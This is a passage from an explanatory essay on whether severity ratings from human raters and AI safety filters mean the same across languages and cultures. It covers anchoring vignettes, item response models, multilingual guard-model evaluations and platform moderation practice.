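In the earlier invented example, the flag rates were identical because harsher content and a later cut-point cancelled out. If every cut-point in B moved by the same amount as the content, the ratings would match at every level too. So when different people rate different texts, their ratings can't show whether B's content is harsher or its raters are more tolerant.

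Anchor items resolve this because researchers assume that their severity is the same in both groups. One anchor fixes the position of B's scale relative to A's. If the groups may also differ in how far apart they spread their ratings, it takes two. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, give a simplified version with continuous ratings and no random error:

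position = (rating − mild anchor's rating) ÷ (severe anchor's rating − mild anchor's rating).

If group A rates the two anchors 2 and 6, a text it rates 4 is halfway between them. If group B rates the same anchors 1 and 3, a text it rates 2 is also halfway.

The choice of anchors is partly circular. To show that a text means the same in both languages, researchers must compare its ratings after allowing for any difference in strictness between the panels. To measure that difference, they need texts that mean the same in both languages. Experts can choose the anchors, but King and colleagues point out that this leaves open how the experts know which ones to choose. Another common method compares each item with the average of all the others, which assumes that the others have no DIF on average. King and colleagues call this inconsistent, because each item is tested for DIF but is also part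 of the standard used to test the others.

If a translator softened every text by the same amount, comparing the texts with one another would not reveal it, and the panel would look lenient. Detecting the softening requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the judgement of bilingual readers who compare the translations with the originals.

### Rating fixed cases

King and colleagues write their own anchors, called anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. People rate them on the same scale as whatever the researchers want to measure.

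Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting the government to address their lack of clean drinking water. One of the five was backing an opposition candidate who seemed likely to win, while another couldn't vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers ranked each respondent's own say against that respondent's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence.

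The same recoding would work for harmful text. In this invented example, two groups each rate three fixed cases and one local post on a scale from 0 to 7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: an insult to a stranger | 2 | 1 |
| Case 2: a threat to hit a neighbour | 5 | 2 |
| Case 3: a plan to kill a neighbour | 7 | 5 |
| A local post | 4 | 3 |
| Recoded position of the post | 3 (between cases 1 and 2) | 5 (between cases 2 and 3) |

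Position 1 means below case 1, position 2 means equal to it, position 3 means between cases 1 and 2, and so on up to 7. A filter that blocks posts rated level 4 or higher would block only A's post. But B's post is worse when measured against the fixed cases, because B's raters put it above a threat to hit someone, while A's raters put A's post below that threat.

Recoding works poorly when the scale has few levels. On a scale of safe, low, medium and high, group B might rate both the insult and the threat as low. Another post that they rated low could belong anywhere from position 2 to position 4. King and colleagues record such ties as a range. They also developed a statistical version that costs less because only a sample of people rate the vignettes. In this version, the cut-points depend on characteristics such as country.

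Both versions need two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the levels the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. With harmful content, a rater might apply a stricter standard to a real post with a named victim than to an invented threat. If only B's raters did this, recoding would make B's posts look worse than they are.

The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same severity in each vignette, apart from random error. A threat to fetch a gun may be more alarming in places where most households own one. If B's raters give that threat a low level because they perceive less danger in it, recoding will treat the low level as a sign of a late cut-point and raise the ratings of all B's posts.

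Checking that both groups put the vignettes in the same order helps but isn't proof, because B's raters could find every vignette milder and still agree on the order. King and colleagues rely mainly on concrete wording, pretests and interviews with respondents. They also concede that no method, including theirs, can make answers comparable if a quantity has completely different meanings in different cultures.

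### A strictness term for every rater

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people in the United States label 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, which compares neighbouring levels:

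log(P(level k) ÷ P(level k − 1)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's "severity" − difficulty of step k.

Confusingly, a rater with high "severity" needs more hatefulness before choosing a higher level, and so would be a lenient moderator. An increase of 0.7 in severity halves the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels.

Each rater labelled 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set. These six and the overlaps among the other 20 link all the raters into one network, so the researchers could compare people who had few or no comments in common. Estimates of rater severity had a reliability of 94%, so the differences between raters were mostly stable rather than noise. The scale runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. It puts defending a group below neutral speech, while Microsoft's hate scale puts defending a group above it.

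The raters couldn't make full use of most of the five-level questions. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the project merged levels on eight of the ten questions to improve the scale. The questions on violence, genocide, dehumanisation and status went from five levels to two. This suggests that raters may struggle with any filter that asks them to tell low, medium and high violence apart, although Microsoft's detailed descriptions may help.

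Sachdeva and Boudol also used the project's data to test whether nine AI models share a scale with the human raters. They fixed the hatefulness of 70 reference comments at the values estimated from the human ratings and had the models answer the same questions. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. After adjusting for this overall difference, the models were still more likely than people to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A single correction for strictness would therefore not align the models with people.

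The models' strictness also depended on whom a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness predicted, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. Both patterns are differential item functioning (DIF), which an average strictness score would hide.

Agreement among the models didn't reveal the problems with their levels. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, yet the estimated steps between levels were out of order, so some middle level was never the most likely answer. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' answers alone, it ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.916) but spaced the most severe questions much further apart.

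All the human raters lived in the United States and the comments are mostly in English, so the project shows how to measure strictness but not whether levels match across languages.

### Separating language from meaning

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied a related model across languages, to AI models' refusals rather than people's ratings. They sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, made up of 16 models with up to four settings for randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million responses in total. The probability of a safe response is

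P(safe) = σ(a_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safely configuration j responds in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe it is in language L |
| β_i | How hard it is to respond safely to prompt i in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes every prompt |
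| τ_iL | How much harder language L makes prompt i in particular, which is DIF |
| a_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

A raw failure rate combines all of these. Separating them showed that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the extreme cases, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". The speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to a slur specific to the United States.

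For anchors, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that differed least between English and the other languages on a standard test for DIF. A stricter traditional procedure had left them with no anchors. The model pulls the anchors' τ towards zero without fixing it there. This seems justified, because a separate check found non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages per anchor, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

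They also ran simulations in which they planted DIF in half of the prompts and selected anchors in the same way. When the DIF made some prompts harder and an equal number easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When it made all the affected prompts harder, 60% did, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random. This one-sided pattern is a serious risk for severity ratings because a translator who softened half of the texts would produce it.

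The choice of reference language also affects which prompts have the highest τ, and so which translations one would suspect of being faulty. When the researchers replaced English with another language, the overall ranking of configurations stayed similar, but the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ typically shared only about 55 entries, though that is far more than chance would produce.

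The study can't show where severity levels begin. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe because most were at the extremes. The same equation could describe severity ratings, with raters in place of the configurations, "medium or higher" in place of "safe", and signs changed where needed. Then γ would measure how far a language's cut-point has shifted, and τ would identify texts whose meaning has changed.

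Every AI model answered in all ten languages, which helps to link the languages. Most people can rate in only one or two, so a study of human raters depends more heavily on its anchors.

It would also have to allow for non-uniform DIF. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models a maths test translated into 11 languages. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between languages was 0.53 for the questions' difficulty but only 0.19 for their slopes, which measure how sharply the questions separate strong models from weak ones. Harmful texts depend more on culture than maths problems do, so there is little reason to expect their slopes to carry over better.

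### Scales with a single question

Most filters return one severity level per harm category, much like a survey with a single question. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a method for such scales. It gives every country the same cut-points but its own average and spread:

P(level k or higher in country g) = Φ((average_g − c_k) ÷ spread_g).

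A penalty pulls the countries' values together, so only well-supported differences stand out. Padgett applied the method to a survey question about happiness. Indonesia had uniform DIF. People there gave higher answers than people in other countries with the same estimated level of happiness. India had non-uniform DIF. Its curve was flatter, so the question separated happy people from unhappy ones less well there.

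Padgett acknowledges that both results have another explanation, since Indonesians may actually be happier and Indians may vary more in how they respond. With only one question, the method can't separate a shifted cut-point from a real difference in averages, or a weaker question from a wider spread of responses. The number of countries with apparent DIF also ranged from four to six, depending on the strength of the penalty.

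If applied to a filter's levels, the method could show that Brazilian posts get higher levels than American ones, but not whether the Brazilian posts are more harmful. Padgett recommends using several questions where possible. A filter's operators can also have many people rate the same texts, whereas in a happiness survey each person rates only their own happiness.

### Does a common scale turn disagreement into error?

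Mishra and colleagues do not assume that all raters share one calibrated scale, and they consider this crucial when raters come from diverse groups. If one group perceives more harm in a text than others do, a model that assumes a common scale may treat the difference as excess strictness and correct for it, so that the text's final score reflects the majority's view.

Removing unreliable raters can make this worse. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) kept 8,472 of its 11,143 raters for the final hate speech scale. It excluded some for good reasons, such as finishing too fast, but it also dropped people whose answers were much more or less random than the model predicted. Someone with a coherent but unusual view of hate speech could give answers that seem random under a model that doesn't include that view.

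Kennedy and colleagues reply that raters don't have to agree with each other as long as each is consistent. The model predicts that a strict rater and a lenient one may give the same comment different levels. It also estimates each rater's strictness, and Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues explain that a classifier can use this estimate to predict how a stricter or more lenient person would label a comment.

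This works for people who are stricter about everything, but not for people who see more harm in particular texts. Sachdeva, Barreto, von Vacano and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied one such case, in which people label comments differently if the comments target their own group. A single strictness number can't represent this, so a model needs terms for combinations of group and text, like Zhang's τ for combinations of language and prompt.

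Statistics can't then show which of those differences are errors. Only the German panel in Multi3Hate considered the meme about New Year in Cologne hateful, and it was probably right about what the meme implied. In a benchmark like Parrish and colleagues', raters judge severity within their own cultural context, so such differences are part of what the researchers want to record.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the common score as the truth, but testing for a common scale is still useful because an operator who applies one threshold everywhere already assumes that such a scale exists. Fitting the model can show where that assumption fails.

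### A study that would settle the question for one filter

None of these studies tested human severity levels across languages. A study that did could start with one filter, one harm category and one threshold, and check whether "medium" violence begins at the same severity in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Malay. It should include at least one language that the vendor didn't test. It also needs two English panels, to show how much panels can differ even when the language is the same.

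The researchers would prepare 300 texts, each in all three languages. Most of the texts would be close to the threshold, because almost everyone agrees about the extremes. A third should originate in each language, so that they aren't all translated in the same direction.

Forty of the 300 would be anchors, chosen before anyone rates them. They should describe plain acts with physical consequences, such as a threat to break someone's arm, and avoid insults and local references. Bilingual readers would check that the versions are equally severe. After the rating, the researchers would drop any anchor with clear DIF and repeat the analysis with random halves of the rest. If the result depends on which half they use, the anchors aren't good enough. The researchers should also plant some deliberately softened translations among the other texts, to test whether the analysis detects them.

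Each panel would have 200 raters, drawn from the general public in that locale rather than from professional moderators. If each person rated 20 anchors and 40 other texts, every anchor would get 100 ratings per panel and each of the other texts about 31. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of half a level, the difference in average strictness between two panels would have a margin of error of about 0.1 levels. A smaller group of bilingual people would rate half of the texts in each of their languages. This would provide a second link between the scales, though bilingual people may judge differently from other people in their locale.

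The researchers would then run the filter on every version and treat it as another rater, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with AI models. For each language, they would estimate the severity at which the filter becomes more likely than not to return "medium". One level here is the distance between the English panels' cut-points for medium and high.

A reasonable limit for the gap between two languages is a quarter of a level. The smallest correction on Microsoft's longer scale is about half a named level, so correcting a gap smaller than that limit would leave the languages further apart than before. The filter passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit, and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. The margin of error would be about 0.15 levels if the filter's spread is half a level, the texts are spread evenly over the two levels around the threshold, and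 the severity of translated anchors varies by about 0.3 levels. A measured gap below 0.10 would then be a pass and one above 0.40 a failure. A gap between those values would require testing with more texts and anchors.

The filter should also fail if its curve is much flatter in one language, for instance if it misses at least 10 percentage points more of the texts one level above its cut-point in that language. If the two English panels place "medium" more than a quarter of a level apart, the study is flawed and can't be used to pass or fail the filter.

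The same ratings would show whether people in the three locales place "medium" at the same severity. This is separate from whether the filter passes, because a filter could pass by applying one standard everywhere even if raters in Malaysia or Brazil place "medium" at a different severity.

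## What should an operator do when the levels do not match?

The answer depends on what the operator wants to keep the same across languages. If a filter ranks texts sensibly in every language but "medium" starts at different levels of harm, moving the threshold in one language can help. But the operator could reasonably set the new threshold in several ways, and these can block very different amounts of text.

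### Three ways to choose a threshold

Suppose an operator blocks English posts at level 4 or above on Microsoft's 0-to-7 scale and needs a threshold for language B. The operator could aim for the same flag rate as in English, the same error rate against local labels, or the same verdicts on a fixed set of reference texts. In this invented example, the operator has 1,000 posts in each language, labeled locally as harmful or harmless, and 40 reference texts that bilingual readers consider equally severe in both languages.

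| Threshold | Posts blocked | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts blocked | Reference texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, level 4 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20 of 40 |
| B, level 3 | 35% | 7% | 25% | 20 of 40 |
| B, level 4 | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12 of 40 |
| B, level 5 | 10% | 43% | 2% | 6 of 40 |

Local raters consider 150 of the posts in B harmful. If the filter blocks posts at level 4 and above, it blocks 200 posts, including 120 of the harmful ones, so it misses 30 of 150, or 20%. An operator who wants to match the English miss rate would therefore choose level 4. They would choose level 5 to match the flag rate and level 3 to match the verdicts on the reference texts.

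The methods give different results because posts in B are harsher, the filter grades texts in B about one level too low, and raters in B tolerate more than English-speaking raters do. Using the reference texts corrects only the filter's mistake. Using local labels also corrects it, but brings in the local raters' more tolerant standard. Setting equal flag rates lets more of the harsher content through, because it corrects for that harshness as if it were another filter mistake.

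An operator can set each language's threshold so that the filter flags the same share of posts in every language, such as 10%. This is useful if flagged posts go to human reviewers who can handle only a tenth of all posts, and it requires only a sample of ordinary posts, without labels. But it doesn't protect users well. If threats surged in one language, the operator would have to raise that language's threshold to keep the flag rate at 10%, and the filter would then let through some posts that it would have flagged before.

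Equal error rates give people in each language similar protection by their own standards, but the operator has to decide which error to equalise. In B, matching English on the share of harmful posts missed gives level 4, while matching it on the share of harmless posts blocked would give level 5. No threshold in B matches English on both. The method also needs many labels. Estimating a miss rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 harmful posts, which means labelling about 1,600 random posts if 15% are harmful.

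Of these methods, only reference texts are meant to block equally severe content everywhere. They need fewer labels, but the texts have to pass the checks for anchor items described earlier, and most should be close to the threshold. The operator should also check that the filter blocks the same 20 texts in both languages. In this example, the operator would have to explain to people in B why the filter blocks a quarter of the posts they consider harmless.

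An operator may need different methods for different harm categories. Reference texts seem the best guide for plans of attack or instructions for suicide, because the danger is much the same in any language. The case for local labels is stronger with insults, since much of the harm depends on how people take them.

Some filters, such as Microsoft's Foundry filter, don't offer level 3 or level 5 as a threshold. If a filter barely detects harm in a language, as Amazon's did with Chinese in Chua and colleagues' test, changing the threshold won't fix it.

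### Letting local panels define the levels

An operator can also change what the levels mean. A panel in Jakarta could write its own examples for each level, adding local extremist symbols to the Nazi and Ku Klux Klan ones in Microsoft's guide. It could also point out slurs that a translator would miss.

The result depends on who is on the panel. Parrish and colleagues recruited four raters each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. All the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu, while the English group had two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic, so no Muslim would have rated a Hindi response that insulted Muslims. The raters were local but didn't represent everyone in India whom a response might harm.

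Choosing raters at random wouldn't solve this. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, 59% of random five-person panels would include no one from it, and fewer than 1% would have a majority from it. If only members of the minority recognise an attack on them as severe, most of the panel will almost always rate it as mild. An operator could recruit extra raters from groups that people often attack and look at their ratings separately.

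If safety and local appropriateness were scored separately, as in Parrish and colleagues' benchmark, an operator could set one safety threshold everywhere and a separate appropriateness threshold for each place. Advice to give someone a clock could then trigger a warning in Taiwan without counting as dangerous anywhere. A single safety threshold would need a common definition of "safe", but that benchmark's definition depends on local law.

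### Guard models that read the rules

Most guard models learn fixed categories during training. Others take a written policy as input each time they classify a text, so an operator can change the rules for one country without retraining the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard* is a pair of such models, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general-purpose models OpenAI developed them from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. The training helped, but even the larger model got at least one policy wrong on more than half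 of the texts.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Many operators working in languages such as Igbo or Quechua are in that position. But the technical report doesn't include a test of how well the models apply a policy in different languages. Its multilingual test uses general-knowledge questions, which OpenAI notes don't directly measure classification.

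Reading a policy also takes more time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal policy-reading model should assess. An operator who copied this design could reintroduce the original problem. If the fast classifier misses a threat in Malay, the policy-reading model will not assess it, however good the Malay policy is.

### Testing policies in African languages

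*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on local policies in ten African languages. It started with questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers. One was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the risks. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an AI model should respond. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions.

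The experts supplied the concerns, and GPT-5 wrote the policies. This is cheaper than asking a panel to write hundreds of rules, but GPT-5 may have misjudged what people in Ghana or Malawi would want.

This table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for some of the models.

| Model | Reads the supplied policy | English conversation and policy | African-language conversation, English policy | African-language conversation and policy |
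|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | No | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Yes | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B (general-purpose) | Yes | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B (general-purpose) | Yes | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |

Models that read the policy mostly did much better than models with fixed categories. But the comparison favours them, because a conversation can break a rule about smoking advice without falling into any of Llama Guard's categories. CultureGuard's score of 67.0 isn't evidence that it recognises violations in African languages, because a model that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half of them broke the rules.

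Translating the policy made both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard perform worse. An operator using them might do better to write the policy with local experts and keep it in English. These were machine translations, though, so careful human ones might work better. When everything was in an African language, the special training for moderation raised the 20B model's score by 2.9 points but lowered the 120B model's by 12.7.

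A model given a written policy can still be less accurate in some languages than in others. When the policy and conversation were in the same African language, models misclassified 24% of conversations in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja. Because the answers were only pass or fail, the test doesn't show whether a model would consistently apply written definitions of low, medium and high severity.

Abdullahi and colleagues had a similar threshold problem when they filtered out bad translations. An AI model scored each translation, and the researchers set the cut-off at 70% after native speakers of four languages checked 20 examples per language. When they applied this cut-off to every language, it removed about three-quarters of the Igbo test items and none of the Ewe ones. No native speaker had checked the Ewe translations, and guard models later made especially many errors in Ewe. Perhaps the scoring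 model couldn't recognise bad Ewe translations. The researchers acknowledge that a single cut-off assumes consistency across languages, which may not exist.

The newer NVIDIA model described by Singh and colleagues also reads policies, but its average F1 for custom policies was only slightly higher than the best rival's (0.85 compared with 0.83), and having it reason before answering didn't consistently help. The evidence so far supports using such models to add rules that a fixed classifier lacks, but not assuming that the same policy will produce the same threshold in two languages.

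### Global and local rules in practice

Social media companies have tried both common and local standards. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) brings together four studies by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The studies cover Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and draw on interviews, focus groups and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. Because companies disclose little about moderation, much of what the researchers report about internal rules comes from moderators and company staff.

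Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply the same rules everywhere, with temporary exceptions for elections and crises. Company representatives said this lets them work at a large scale, treats users equally and makes it harder for governments to demand changes. Moderators found one set of rules easier to learn.

But many of these rules come from American law and norms, and they miss some local harms. Tamil users reported that platforms didn't act on caste-based harassment because the platforms' policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Moderators of Quechua content worked with policies that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so moderators had no clear rule to enforce and posts containing those terms stayed up. A lower threshold wouldn't fix this, because the rules don't cover the harm at all.

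TikTok adapts some of its rules to regions or countries. Moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. TikTok allowed videos about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, if they came from Kenya but not if they came from Tanzania. Both countries use Kiswahili, so an operator who set thresholds by language alone couldn't reproduce this rule.

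Local rules are also harder to apply. Moderators, who had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, repeatedly told the researchers that they forgot which interpretation belonged to which region, and some couldn't recall the differences during their interviews. Even under local rules, companies often assigned them material from countries they didn't know well. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge a Gulf dialect, for example.

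JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, tries to avoid this by matching content with moderators who know the country and its variety of Kiswahili. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are satisfied, but it has only about three million of them and relies mainly on people rather than automated filters. It's unclear whether a much larger company could afford to do the same.

In the survey, about 58% of Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of Kiswahili respondents. This difference doesn't show which approach works better, because respondents used several platforms with different rules and may also have posted about different things.

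### Who should decide what counts as severe?

Supporters of local thresholds can point to Jiang and colleagues' survey, in which respondents in different countries ranked many harms very differently. In practice, a common threshold often comes from the United States. As the caste example shows, people who face a kind of abuse that rule-writers elsewhere have never encountered get less protection, even if a company applies its rules consistently.

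Supporters of a common standard worry about the people who lose out under local norms. Elswah and colleagues warn that tailoring rules to national values can suppress posts about women's rights, politics or LGBTQ+ people. One Indian company didn't allow criticism in Tamil of Periyar, a thinker many people in South India celebrate, but would allow it in another Indian language. Local panels might well rate such criticism as severe. Their rating would reflect how strongly people feel about him, and the platform would still have to decide whether to protect a public figure's reputation in this way.

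Governments can also raise or lower local thresholds. *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes a pervasive pattern of states failing to prosecute real incitement while using incitement laws to persecute minorities. An operator who used local court decisions as the reference for "high" severity could copy this pattern.

A common standard may protect somewhat against government pressure, but there is little evidence of how much. An American company's policy lead told Elswah and colleagues that the team considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or when government actors applied pressure. Under that arrangement, a government could get local changes that would be unavailable to Tamil users worried about caste abuse.

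### A common test that takes account of context

The Rabat Plan of Action offers a way to apply one standard without ignoring local conditions. Experts adopted it at a United Nations meeting in Morocco in 2012, after workshops in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. It proposes six things to consider when deciding whether incitement to hatred is severe enough to be a crime:

- the social and political context
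- the speaker's position and standing with the audience
- whether the speaker intended to incite hatred
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct and provocative it is
- how far and how often the speech spreads
- how likely it is to lead to action against the group, and how soon

Suppose someone posts that members of an ethnic group "should get what they deserve". The post might be ugly but unlikely to lead to violence if it comes from an unknown account in a peaceful town. It could be very dangerous if a popular politician writes it a day after riots against that group. The test can give the two posts different results under the same standard because the local facts change the likely harm.

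It also helps to separate local conditions that change how much harm a text might cause from local attitudes about what is acceptable. A recent massacre should raise the severity of a threat because it makes violence more likely, but a majority's dislike of a minority religion should not make criticism of the majority's own beliefs more severe. OHCHR says that restrictions should protect people, not shield religions or institutions from criticism. On this view, local raters are useful mainly for judging what a text means and what it might cause, and less for deciding whether it is acceptable.

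The plan can only partly guide an operator. Its test is for crimes, so it sets a very high bar and gives little help in deciding where "medium" begins. It doesn't weight the six considerations, so two careful people could still disagree. A filter that processes only the text also has no information about who wrote it, how many people will read it or whether there was a riot yesterday. A social media company could take some of this into account, for example by using a stricter threshold for incitement in a region during an outbreak of violence, but a chatbot operator would usually know much less.

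### One questionnaire, different ratings

Age ratings for games show how a system can separate describing content from judging it. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) gives developers a single questionnaire about matters such as violence, sexual content and gambling. According to IARC's *FAQs*, each participating rating authority uses its own algorithm to turn the same answers into a rating based on local standards. IARC lists nine authorities, including those for Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Germany. Elsewhere, the system gives a generic rating, as ESRB's *Republic of Korea's Game Rating and Administration Committee (GRAC) Becomes Newest Participant* explains.

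IARC says it has rated more than 19 million games and apps. Ratings come out immediately, before an authority has looked at the game, and the authorities correct mistakes later. Users see only the rating for their own region, so a rating in Brazil does not have to mean the same as one in Germany.

One authority can also change its standard for a particular kind of content. In October 2026, PEGI, the authority for the UK and most of Europe, began raising the ratings of some digital-only games already on sale that contain paid random items (Steininger, 2026, *Paid Random Items*). The new rating is 16 (焦生肉, 2026, *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新*). To do this, PEGI didn't have to persuade every other authority that such items were equally harmful to children.

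A content filter could work in a similar way. A classifier would first label concrete features of a text, such as whether it threatens a particular person, describes a usable method or insults a group. A table for each locale would then convert those labels into a level. The tables could be identical for threats to life but differ for nudity or swearing. Anyone who objected to the level in one country could see whether the classifier had mislabeled the text or the local table was stricter.

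This would be harder than rating games because developers know what is in their own games, while a classifier would have to recognise a threat in Malay or Tamil, and its answers to each question would need testing across languages. The tables would also give power to whoever wrote them. Adults can still play a game with a high age rating, but if a local table graded criticism of a government as "high", that criticism would be removed for everyone.
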